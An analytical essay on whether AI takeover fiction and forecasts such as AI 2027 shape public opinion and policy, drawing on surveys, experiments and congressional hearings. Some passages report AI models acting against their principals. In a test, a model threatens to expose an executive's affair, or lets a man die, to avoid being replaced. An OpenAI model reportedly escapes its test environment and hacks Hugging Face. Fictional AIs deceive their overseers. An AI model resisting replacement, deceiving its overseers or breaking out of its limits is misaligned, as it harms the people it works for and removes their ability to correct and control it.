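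Ipsos found that opposition to autonomous weapons rose from 56 percent of people in January 2017 to 61 percent in December 2018. *Slaughterbots* came out between the two polls, but its two million views amount to well under one percent of the adults in the 26 countries that the second poll covered, too few to have produced the five-point rise directly, even if every viewer had changed sides. News coverage might have carried the film's message further, but other newspaper coverage of AI in those two years might also have influenced opinion.

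The claim that the film influenced diplomats does badly on the four checks. The film was shown in the same city and week as the experts' meeting, but there is no list of who attended, and accounts of the event record no delegate's reaction. The decision that followed was modest. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018), the experts recommended ten more days of meetings in 2018, and the treaty's members agreed on 24 November.

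That decision also has an obvious alternative explanation. ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part, describes the session as the start of a formal process after three years of informal meetings, with 86 countries present. The members had set up the group of experts at the end of 2016, almost a year before the film came out, and such groups usually meet again after their first formal session.

The institute tried again in 2021, releasing a sequel, *if human: kill()*, ahead of that year's Geneva conference (CHAI, *Future of Life Institute*, 2021). Russell took part in a panel discussion about the sequel. The conference ended with an agreement to continue talks.

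### The decision of November 2026

The talks produced a slightly firmer result on 21 November 2026. After a week in Geneva, the treaty's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to the Associated Press report carried as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). After thirteen years of discussion, governments will now start to develop rules, but they have not decided whether those rules will be binding.

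Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant achievement", while conceding that the glass might look half empty. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate had been watered down. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook immediately, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. According to ABC News, both countries want fewer restrictions on developing such weapons.

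The outcome of the treaty talks is a poor guide to whether stories persuaded anyone, because the convention's 128 members decide by consensus and a single government can block an agreement. Most countries already backed work towards a treaty. A film could have persuaded a hundred delegations without changing the text, because the few governments whose objections mattered were building the weapons.

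Accounts of the conference point to real wars and do not link its decision to fiction. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, traces the call for a treaty to the growing use of autonomous weapons, especially drones, in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. Activists are more cautious, saying that armed drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few places but have not yet spread widely. News reports of a diplomatic meeting would seldom mention a film, so the lack of any such mention is weak evidence that fiction had no influence. But the deployments are enough to explain the urgency, and if people judge a danger by how easily they can picture it, a fictional drone attack adds less once television shows real ones.

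The only visible link back to *Slaughterbots* is Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and was among the activists the Associated Press quoted that Saturday. He complained that governments were content to talk for a fourteenth year "while these weapons enable atrocities", an argument based on current events, not on the film.

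## AI takeover stories and public opinion

The film *Slaughterbots* leaves out the rebellious machine of *The Terminator*. People who warn of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back, can't leave it out, because they fear a machine that escapes its makers. The public has already seen this danger in films, and commentators disagree about how those films have affected people's view of it.

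### Two complaints about Hollywood

Some people complain that films like *The Terminator* make the public irrationally afraid. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) describes a line of research according to which clichéd, hostile portrayals turn people directly against a technology. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that such stories distract the public from what AI can currently do.

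Others complain that the films make the danger look silly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that killer robots and charismatic heroes lead audiences to associate takeover with superhero villains rather than sober policy debate. This is a practical problem for Trippenbach, who works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand rules for AI.

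Viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* left the cinema more worried about climate change but less sure that it would happen. A film about AI takeover might also raise a person's concern while making a takeover seem less likely to them. Most research on AI and science fiction measures general support for AI, not concern or perceived likelihood.

### Science fiction fans and everyone else

The strongest survey evidence comes from a panel study, *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022). The researchers interviewed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They scored each person's support for AI from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it.

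How often people watched science fiction predicted neither their support for AI in March nor any change in it by the autumn. After adjusting for politics, age, education and other factors, support rose about 0.06 points more among people who watched nearly every day than among people who hardly ever watched. The data are consistent with anything from roughly 0.1 points less to 0.2 points more, so six months of viewing can't have turned many people against AI.

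But by 2020, most adults had known for decades about the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Any effect of those films was already reflected in the March answers, so the panel could detect only what another six months of science fiction added.

Brewer and colleagues did find links within particular groups, but in opposite directions. Among people who regularly followed technology news, keen science fiction viewers had a predicted score of 2.89 and non-viewers 2.30. Among keen viewers, those who regularly talked about technology had a predicted score of 1.77, and those who never did 2.65. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly favourable to AI, made the friendly machines of fiction seem more believable, while menacing machines gave people more to talk about. That may be so, but these combinations explained less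 than one additional percentage point of the variation in attitudes. The predicted scores are also for extreme cases, such as someone who watches science fiction and discusses technology nearly every day, which few people do.

The first interview also included an open question about what came to mind when people thought of AI. About 11 percent mentioned science fiction, and 35 people named *The Terminator* or its computer system, Skynet. Only 56 people, or 3 percent, mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. Those who mentioned fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else, but those who described a danger, whether takeover, surveillance or lost jobs, supported it less.

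*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a spring 2020 survey that gave 1,222 Americans a list of things AI might be able to do. "Take over the world" was ticked by 228 people (19 percent), and replacing human jobs by 624. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to tick "take over the world".

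Nader and colleagues also report that people who found AI in entertainment realistic were 1.3 times as likely to believe in a possible takeover as those who found it unrealistic. The shares were 24 percent (108 of 455) and 19 percent (33 of 175), a difference that chance could easily produce. Among people who took a side on AI's future, those who found the portrayals realistic were also more likely to be hopeful (83 percent, compared with 64 percent). Belief in a takeover could also affect how realistic the portrayals seem, since someone who already holds that belief has a reason to call *The Terminator* realistic.

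The survey gives some support to the complaint that the films make the danger look silly. In it, 49 percent of respondents called the AI in the *Terminator* films unrealistic, and 35 percent called it realistic. But people can find the films unrealistic and still think the danger is real. In focus groups that Nader and colleagues held at the University of Texas, the only participant who took doomsday seriously thought it would look nothing like the films. In that person's scenario, a system brilliant in one respect and stupid in another would wreck the world by accident while trying to optimise some product.

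Surveys tend to find that people who have seen more robot films feel more warmly toward robots. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reports this as a preliminary finding. Mental Floss's *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds* describes a study of 379 people aged 60 to 86, in which those who could recall more robot films had more positive attitudes, however the films portrayed robots. *The Terminator* was among the films they named most often. Similarly, in a 2024 survey of 1,015 Americans, frequent science fiction viewers were more favourable to uploading human minds to computers, a technology that does not exist. Young and Carpenter's survey is an exception, as the devoted fans in it were more hostile to autonomous weapons.

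Selection effects could produce all of these results. People who like robots choose films about robots, which would make the audience look friendly to AI even if the films frightened them a little. If the films mostly attract people who distrust machines, as may have happened in the survey on autonomous weapons, the audience would look hostile. If they attract both groups, the differences could cancel out and produce the lack of an average effect that Brewer and colleagues found, even if the films did change viewers' opinions.

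It is also hard to find anyone the films have not reached. A Hungarian student told Vicsek and Pinter, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." If people pick up the plot from jokes and conversation, comparing viewers with non-viewers will understate any effect the film has had.

### Vivid disasters, a long way off

Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. They held half of the interviews in 2021–22, before the release of ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25, after it. Each student imagined a very bad future and a very good one with AI and robots, however unlikely, and then said what they expected to happen.

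Fifty of the 60 students interviewed brought up science fiction without prompting. They easily described bad futures, and about a third sometimes only named a film and relied on the interviewer to infer the rest. One complete answer was "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were less detailed, with better hospitals and robots that wash the dishes. Seven of the eight students who said science fiction had not influenced them still referred to it.

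Few of the students expected the disasters they had described. Two thought science fiction highly realistic and six thought it entirely unrealistic, while most of the others thought it greatly exaggerated a real problem. They tended to put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. If people judge a danger by how easily they can picture it, these students should have thought takeover likely, because they could picture it very easily, but they also knew that the picture came from fiction.

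The interviews therefore support a milder version of the second complaint. Most students placed the danger far in the future rather than dismissing it, and someone who expects trouble in 2150 has little reason to want a law this year. A few reacted against the gloom of the films and became more favourable to AI. However, the interviewers asked for a very negative future with robots in it, which is almost asking for a film plot, and 60 students in one city can't represent the public.

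### An experiment with a friendly robot

For *Meaning Through Fiction*, Markus Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films. In the full-length film *Robot & Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. The control film was about journalists and a man who is inventing a time machine. Students found the two films equally absorbing.

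People who had seen *Robot & Frank* had a much clearer idea of what a humanlike care robot is. They scored a full point higher on a five-point scale straight after the film and 0.97 points higher about 16 days later. This is an unusually large effect, but the scale included statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", and the film shows a robot doing chores for an elderly man.

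Students who had seen the robot film were only slightly more willing to use such a robot, by 0.16 points, and by 0.12 points after the delay, each with a margin of error of about half a point. Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect route, in which the film gives people a clearer idea of the robot, which makes it seem a better fit with their own lives, which in turn makes them more willing to use one. Only the first step rests on random assignment. The others are correlations between answers, and a student who likes robots will probably answer all the questions favourably.

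Appel and colleagues allow that a film about dangerous technology might have a different effect. Still, the students kept an idea of how the machine works, and little in the next two weeks was likely to correct it. This suggests that viewers of *The Terminator* may keep a similarly clear idea of takeover as a war against metal soldiers long after the fright has gone. That idea could make other routes to takeover, such as an AI system quietly copying itself to other computers, harder to recognise.

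### Headlines, short stories and arguments

The largest experiments on warnings about AI catastrophe used news rather than fiction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

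The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the standard deviation on such a scale is typically about one point, these increases are about a quarter of a standard deviation, close to the average effect of stories on beliefs. The evidence was weaker on a ten-point scale. The ratings are also ambiguous because people rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, and a person can be sure that AI could cause a catastrophe but still think that it won't.

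Hoes and Gilardi's main finding is that headlines about existential risk did not consistently distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, the headlines seemed to make people rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. In the third, with 4,800 participants, people who saw the headlines rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance. People in every group rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi report no later measurement, so it is unknown how long the added belief in catastrophe lasted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that officials and funders could be distracted even if ordinary readers are not.

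Tabi Ward's team asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia to read one of several short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or a chemical weapon designed with AI. Each story had one version that followed a single victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Concern about AI rose after every story, but it rose more after the single-victim versions. Readers found those versions more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference.

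The comparison between victims and statistics is good evidence because it was randomized. The general rise in concern is weaker evidence because everyone read a story about AI going wrong and then answered the same questions again. Three of the four subjects came from real news reports. The fourth, about a nerve agent, was set in the future, and its version with a victim was the most compelling of all the stories. An invented victim can therefore be as compelling as a real one. This is relevant to AI takeover, which has no victims yet, though none of Ward's stories was about takeover.

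*The As-If Machine* (2026) presents an AI system from the University of Michigan that helps people write a story about their own lives under a different policy. Compared with an ordinary written scenario, these stories made distant risks feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations on two topics. They also raised support for policies on satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations, but shifted attitudes to science funding by only 0.16. Compared with writing about something unrelated, the gain on science funding was 0.10, which could be due to chance. Few people have firm opinions about satellite security, so a story could probably influence their views more easily. By the same reasoning, stories about AI takeover could change policy support more easily before chatbots became widely used.

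In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 short arguments on six themes, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Arguments about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst, and the ranking varied little with age or politics. But this method only ranks arguments against each other, so the lowest-ranked may still persuade people, and the highest-ranked may only repeat what they already think.

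They explain the result partly by saying that people have no experience of anything like takeover. They think *The Day After* worked in 1983 because many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The comparison gives the film too much credit, since surveys of its audience mostly found more fear of nuclear war and more attention to it, but hardly any change in support for policies.

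The most recent evidence comes from focus groups held in July and August 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script as they listened to it. The July script gave warnings from the heads of AI companies as the reason to worry about catastrophe, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script replaced the warnings with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophic risks then stopped seeming like implausible scaremongering.

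After hearing about the incident, participants began to mention *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The August script had acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, which may have prompted them. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants, had no control group, and changed other arguments in the script at the same time. Even so, this is the only test in which people heard about the films and a real incident together, and the comparison with fiction evidently didn't make the incident seem silly.

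The table sorts the tests that dealt with AI or robots by what people saw, heard or read.

| Material | Kind | Participants | Who received what | Asked again later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Robot & Frank* | Fiction, friendly robot | 56 | Chance decided | After about 16 days |
| Existential-risk news | Headlines | 10,800 | Chance decided | No follow-up reported |
| Victims or statistics | Short stories, mostly from real news | 1,794 | Chance decided the story | No follow-up reported |
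| Messages on six themes | Arguments | 1,063 | Everyone compared messages | No follow-up reported |
| Scripts on AI risk | Arguments and a real incident | Not stated | Separate rounds, no control group | No follow-up reported |

The table includes no takeover story. A brief search found no experiment that randomly assigned people to watch a takeover film of any length or to read a takeover scenario such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast written partly as a story. It also found no study that measured such a story's effect after a delay. The closest experiment is from 2021, described by Brewer and colleagues, and it combined text about AI with pictures. People who read that AI could run out of control and saw images of menacing film machines such as Skynet supported AI least, and those who read about progress and saw friendly robots supported it most. A picture of Skynet may remind people of a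 film, but it has no plot or characters to absorb them.

### Old films and new chatbots

*The Terminator* came out in 1984 and *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans captive in a simulated world, in 1999. If such films were the main source of concern about AI, concern should have been high long before chatbots, or should have risen when new films came out. Nobody can check the early years, because few pollsters were asking about AI then. Our World in Data (2026) describes two recurring YouGov surveys, about automation at work and about robots surpassing human intelligence, as among the few sources that show trends. The automation series starts in January 2021.

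Pew Research Center (2026) has also asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

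Nearly all of the change came between Pew's surveys of mid-December 2022 and early August 2023, when the share who were mainly concerned rose by 14 points. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two weeks before the first survey, so most people probably first encountered it between the two. The old films had been available throughout, so they can't explain why concern rose in those months.

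The timing of one film complicates this argument. *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, whose villain is a rogue AI, opened in July 2023. But if one adult in ten saw it, it could have raised the national figure by only about one point, by the same calculation as for *Pandora*. A sequel with the same villain followed in May 2025, and Pew's figure barely changed, from 51 percent in 2024 to 50 percent in 2025.

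Pew asked about daily life, however, so people could be concerned about homework or jobs without thinking about takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which the share concerned about losing control of AI held steady at around 60 percent. They also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even after leading scientists and company heads signed a public statement on the risk of extinction in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that young people had killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. These reports were about real, named victims, and stories of that kind raised concern most in Ward's experiment.

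Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened again in 2026 after two years of improvement, according to a survey by Gallup and Bentley University (Gallup, 2026). Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier, including nearly half of adults under 30. Young adults became more sceptical about AI's overall impact, its effect on jobs and the way businesses use it, concerns that come more from work and school than from films such as *The Terminator*.

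Vicsek and Pinter found a similar change among students in Budapest. In the first round of interviews, students often relied mainly on science fiction. By 2024–25, many had used ChatGPT or similar programs, and they relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought using AI had shown how much the films exaggerated. Others thought the films might have been partly right, given that a program could already hold a conversation.

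That last reaction suggests that old films may do little by themselves but shape how people understand a real incident when one comes, as *The China Syndrome* may have done for the accident at Three Mile Island. Neither the Pew series nor the surveys of viewers could detect such an effect. Pew's latest survey, in June 2026, was too early, because the full extent of the Hugging Face incident came out only between the July and August focus groups. An experiment could test this with four groups, who would see a takeover film, a news report of a real incident, both or neither. If the film strengthened the report's effect by 0.2 standard deviations, about 800 people in each group, or 3,200 in all, would probably be enough to detect it. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than three times as many.

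Support for regulating AI may not depend much on takeover stories or fear of catastrophe. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Engagious found in July that participants backed all six policies it described, including a compulsory "kill switch" and government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

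## AI takeover stories and policymakers

Many Americans want stricter rules on AI whether or not they fear a catastrophe, so takeover stories may influence policy more through the few officials who write the rules than through voters. Three officials have had documented encounters with such stories. President Joe Biden watched a spy film about a rogue AI in the same year he signed a major order on AI. Vice President JD Vance read a forecast written as a story, and a senior congressman played a clip from *The Matrix* at a hearing.

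### Biden and the Entity

President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David, according to an Associated Press story that Fortune (2023) carried on 30 October, the day he signed his executive order on AI. The film's villain is the Entity, a conscious AI that has turned on its makers and, in the opening minutes, sinks a submarine and kills the crew. The story's source was Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

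Reed sounds half-joking, and his remark assumes that Biden was probably already worried. But two days later, another Fortune article said that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, which Reed had not claimed.

There is good evidence that Biden saw the film but little evidence of how he reacted. Reed described the film's effect on Biden without quoting anything he said. Biden is not known to have asked a question like the one Reagan put to his top general after watching *WarGames*.

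President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government when they trained very powerful models and to share the results of safety tests. Among the dangers such models might pose, it listed evading human control through deception, which is what the Entity, the AI in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, does. But the same passage listed help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and much of the order dealt with matters the film never touches, such as privacy, discrimination and visas for AI experts.

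Months of meetings came before the drafting of Biden's AI order, according to the same Associated Press story in Fortune. His science advisers devoted two sessions to AI, his Cabinet discussed it twice, and he questioned technology executives and campaigners at several gatherings. Reed recalled that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog and had learned about voice cloning. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed, describes him as already developing the administration's AI strategy in spring 2023 and inviting critics of the industry to the White House.

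*Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary safety promises from seven AI companies and said that it was already developing an executive order. Even if Biden saw the film on its first weekend, it is very unlikely to have prompted that work. The claim that the film led to the order fails because other causes were already at work, and the film probably did no more than give Biden an image of a risk that already worried him. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

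### A forecast written as a story

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is between fiction and analysis. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before, worried that the company was putting speed ahead of safety. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a small AI forecasting non-profit. He and four co-authors used trend estimates, role-playing exercises and comments from about a hundred people to write a month-by-month narrative.

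In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to do its own research, so each generation speeds up work on the next. China steals one of the models. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, has been deceiving them, and a committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using it because it fears losing the lead over China, and a few years later the AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a handful of people control the most powerful technology on earth. Even this ending depends on the United States having a large enough lead to slow down for safety.

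Vance brought up the forecast himself in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, released on 21 May 2025 on the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times*. Douthat had recently interviewed Kokotajlo on the same podcast. Vance said that he worried about the subject and had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", though he hadn't listened to the episode. Setting aside what he called the ultimate Skynet scenario, Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-run AI. He also said he looked forward to moral guidance on AI from Pope Leo (Catholic News Agency, 2025).

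Vance has said that he read *AI 2027* and has described his reaction, but there is no record of a policy decision that followed from it. The administration's AI Action Plan came out two months after his remarks. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that the plan's first line put the United States in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan called for fewer regulatory barriers and faster building of data centres. It also promised research on understanding and controlling AI systems, which would fit the concerns of *AI 2027*, but no evidence links that promise to Vance's reading.

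People who fear an AI takeover disagreed about what the interview showed. Some thought that if the scenario was meant to make officials take a pause seriously, it had failed completely, because officials choosing between pausing and beating China will always choose to beat China. Others found this uncharitable. Washington had seen technology as a contest with China for a decade, so they thought it remarkable that a single piece of writing had led a vice president not to dismiss a pause out of hand.

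The defenders are right about where Vance's answer came from. In Paris that February, before the scenario came out, he had told a summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". But the interview is weaker evidence of persuasion than they suggest, because Douthat was the one who raised the pause. The difference in Vance's tone between February and May might reflect what he had read, but it might equally reflect the change of audience from European regulators to a sympathetic columnist. He knew the argument for a pause by May, but there is no sign that he supported one.

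In an exchange with readers on the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo ranked getting the ideas right as the first aim, explaining them engagingly to a wide audience second, and reaching powerful groups "maybe third".

The same exchange brought out a drawback of telling a forecast as a story that has to happen in a particular year. Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was 2028, and a co-author's was 2030 or 2032. But the year in the title is 2027, and one reader told him that it had become his claim to fame, for better or worse.

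If an AI takeover scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11 percent chance of happening. A reader who finds each step plausible may still conclude that the ending is likely. An official can make the opposite mistake and dismiss the danger because one step is implausible, even though other sequences might lead to the same outcome.

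### The Matrix at a hearing

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, began his opening statement with a woman who could speak again after a stroke, thanks to AI. He followed with a therapy chatbot that had encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents, and news footage of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. Next he played a scene from *The Matrix*, and he ended with a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before the company released human-level AI.

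He explained that the clip showed the last humans fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He said China was making an all-out push to dominate this kind of AI, which would seek to "surveil and suppress us at every turn", and that the nightmare "should be a wake-up call for Congress". He also argued that nobody should release such a system, American or Chinese, until they knew it was safe. He was working on a bill to require such systems to share human values and obey the laws that bind people.

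Within about a minute of playing the clip from *The Matrix*, Krishnamoorthi described two dangers to the committee: that China would develop powerful AI first, and that the machines themselves would be a threat. The obvious remedy for the first is to build faster, but the second calls for holding back any system that might escape, including one's own. The film illustrates the second danger, since the humans lose to the machines regardless of who built them.

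He clearly did not get his position from the film, since the bill was already in preparation when he played it. That day he and the committee's Republican chairman also introduced a bill to keep Chinese and Russian AI models out of the federal government, which followed from the committee's investigation of the Chinese company DeepSeek. He was using the film as an exhibit, as members of Congress had once used *WarGames*, and it might have influenced his colleagues.

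Nobody mentioned *The Matrix* again in the hearing, which lasted an hour and forty minutes. If the film influenced them, they didn't say so. They returned instead to laboratory tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a test that gave the company's model Claude Opus 4 a job at an invented firm, with access to emails. The emails implied that an executive who was having an affair would soon replace the model. In some runs the model threatened to expose the affair. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, called this disturbing and asked whether he should be worried. After Clark reassured him, Dunn said, "I am not sure I feel a lot better". Krishnamoorthi also moved on from the film, to a test in which an AI system let a man die to avoid being replaced.

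The test was also fiction in a sense, since researchers wrote its plot and the villain's motive. But the AI's conduct in it was real, and the members of Congress treated the test as evidence, which they did not do with the film.

Fear did little to bring the members to agreement on policy. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members, concluded that the country had to win the AI race, and asked whether too much attention to safety would slow it down. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, also wanted to win, but he wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most dangerous uses. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, thought American companies would win if the government would "get out of the way". Near the end, he asked what line China must not cross. The witness Mark Beall, a former Pentagon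 official, answered that it was AI that can build its own successors. Moran agreed, though Beall had described such AI as a danger whichever country built it.

Beall also made the clearest attempt to separate the two dangers. He told the committee that America was in one race with China for commercial and military advantage, and in another, which he called "humanity against time", towards systems people might lose control of. For the second, he recommended a classified programme to test for loss of control and, if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, a narrow dialogue with Beijing. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked what would happen if any state, including the United States, lost control of its AI, but her time ran out and the witnesses had to answer in writing.

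This committee's members are not typical of Congress, because the committee exists to address competition with China. The hearing's conclusion was also already in its subtitle, *Why U.S. AI Must Lead*. A consumer protection committee might have responded to the same clip by discussing product liability.

### The race came first

The remedy most members turned to, staying ahead of China, is older than the current alarm about AI takeover. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, when China announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones pull ahead. Opponents of a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models used the same argument in 2024, on a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Officials who later became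 frightened of rogue AI could therefore draw on an existing idea of how to respond.

Transformer is not neutral. The article argues that the race story serves the companies that tell it, and quotes one of its author's collaborators calling the most extreme version a "dangerous fiction". It notes that China's main AI strategy never mentions human-level AI, but acknowledges that the heads of several Chinese companies say they are pursuing it. The race is therefore partly real, and the story may be making it more so. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening of the American plan had made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules.

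In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied online that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation "set the global standard". He did not deny that AI was dangerous, but he tied safety to American leadership. A White House official had recommended a similar response to *The Day After* in 1983, advising colleagues to grant everything the film showed about nuclear war and then argue about how to prevent one.

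Domestic politics can also block a remedy. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter reports that an order on AI and cybersecurity collapsed in 2026, hours before Trump was due to sign it in front of technology executives. One of his senior advisers and some in the industry had objected, and Trump was already reluctant to regulate AI.

### "Science fiction" as a dismissal

Officials and companies can also use takeover films to dismiss warnings about AI. In June 2023 Paul Scully, a British technology minister, said that people who talked only about a "Terminator-style scenario" would miss the good that AI was already doing. The same month the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay mocking newspapers for illustrating every AI panic with a red-eyed robot from the *Terminator* films. He called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error and said the greatest risk of AI was Chinese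 dominance.

People still invoke "science fiction" in debates about AI policy. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said that AI policy should rest on science, not science fiction. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, which would lose sales if AI development slowed, complained that well-respected people had done damage with a "science fiction narrative" about the end of the world. Senator Richard Blumenthal used the comparison to opposite effect when he opened a hearing in May 2023 by saying that the new AI systems were "no longer fantasies of science fiction".

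Dismissing AI takeover as science fiction is a poor argument. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, which had no bearing on whether physicists could build them. A better argument, which Li's remark comes close to, is that nobody has seen a takeover, the details are imagined, and rules written against an imagined danger may neglect harms that people already suffer. That is a fair worry about officials, even though experiments with ordinary readers found that headlines about extinction did not consistently distract them from present harms.

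Kokotajlo replied on the AI Futures Project blog that critics had been calling the risk non-credible science fiction for decades, but that it was getting harder to do so "with a straight face". The biggest technology companies, he wrote, now said openly that they would soon build superintelligence, and the world's most-cited AI scientists said that it could kill everyone.

A list of eminent people who worry about AI takeover shows that the worry is not confined to film fans, but not that it is correct. The list relies on authority, and a sceptic can answer that companies profit from making their products sound powerful. According to The Free Press, a former OpenAI researcher's warnings about AI in June 2024 still sounded like science fiction to many Americans, although he had seen the work from the inside. Focus groups in summer 2026 suggested that real incidents answer the charge of science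 fiction better than any such list.

### What officials cite in 2026

Scully's government hosted an international summit on AI safety within five months of his remark and set up what is now Britain's AI Security Institute. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham gave the strongest warning yet from a British prime minister, telling a committee of MPs that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI. The institute supplied most of his case. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists his reasons: a letter from the institute, conversations that weekend with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the prospect of AI that improves itself without human direction. He also pointed to a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. The announcement mentions no film, novel, scenario or open letter from AI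 workers.

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which the institute's leaders told Prime Minister Burnham that there were "no known methods" for making sure that a model always does what its developers intend. To show how much AI research machines were already doing, they reported that OpenAI had valued its research agents' use in September at roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, not counting shares. AI that speeds up the development of better AI drives the plot of *AI 2027*. A year and a half after the story came out, the prime minister was reading about the early stages of that process.

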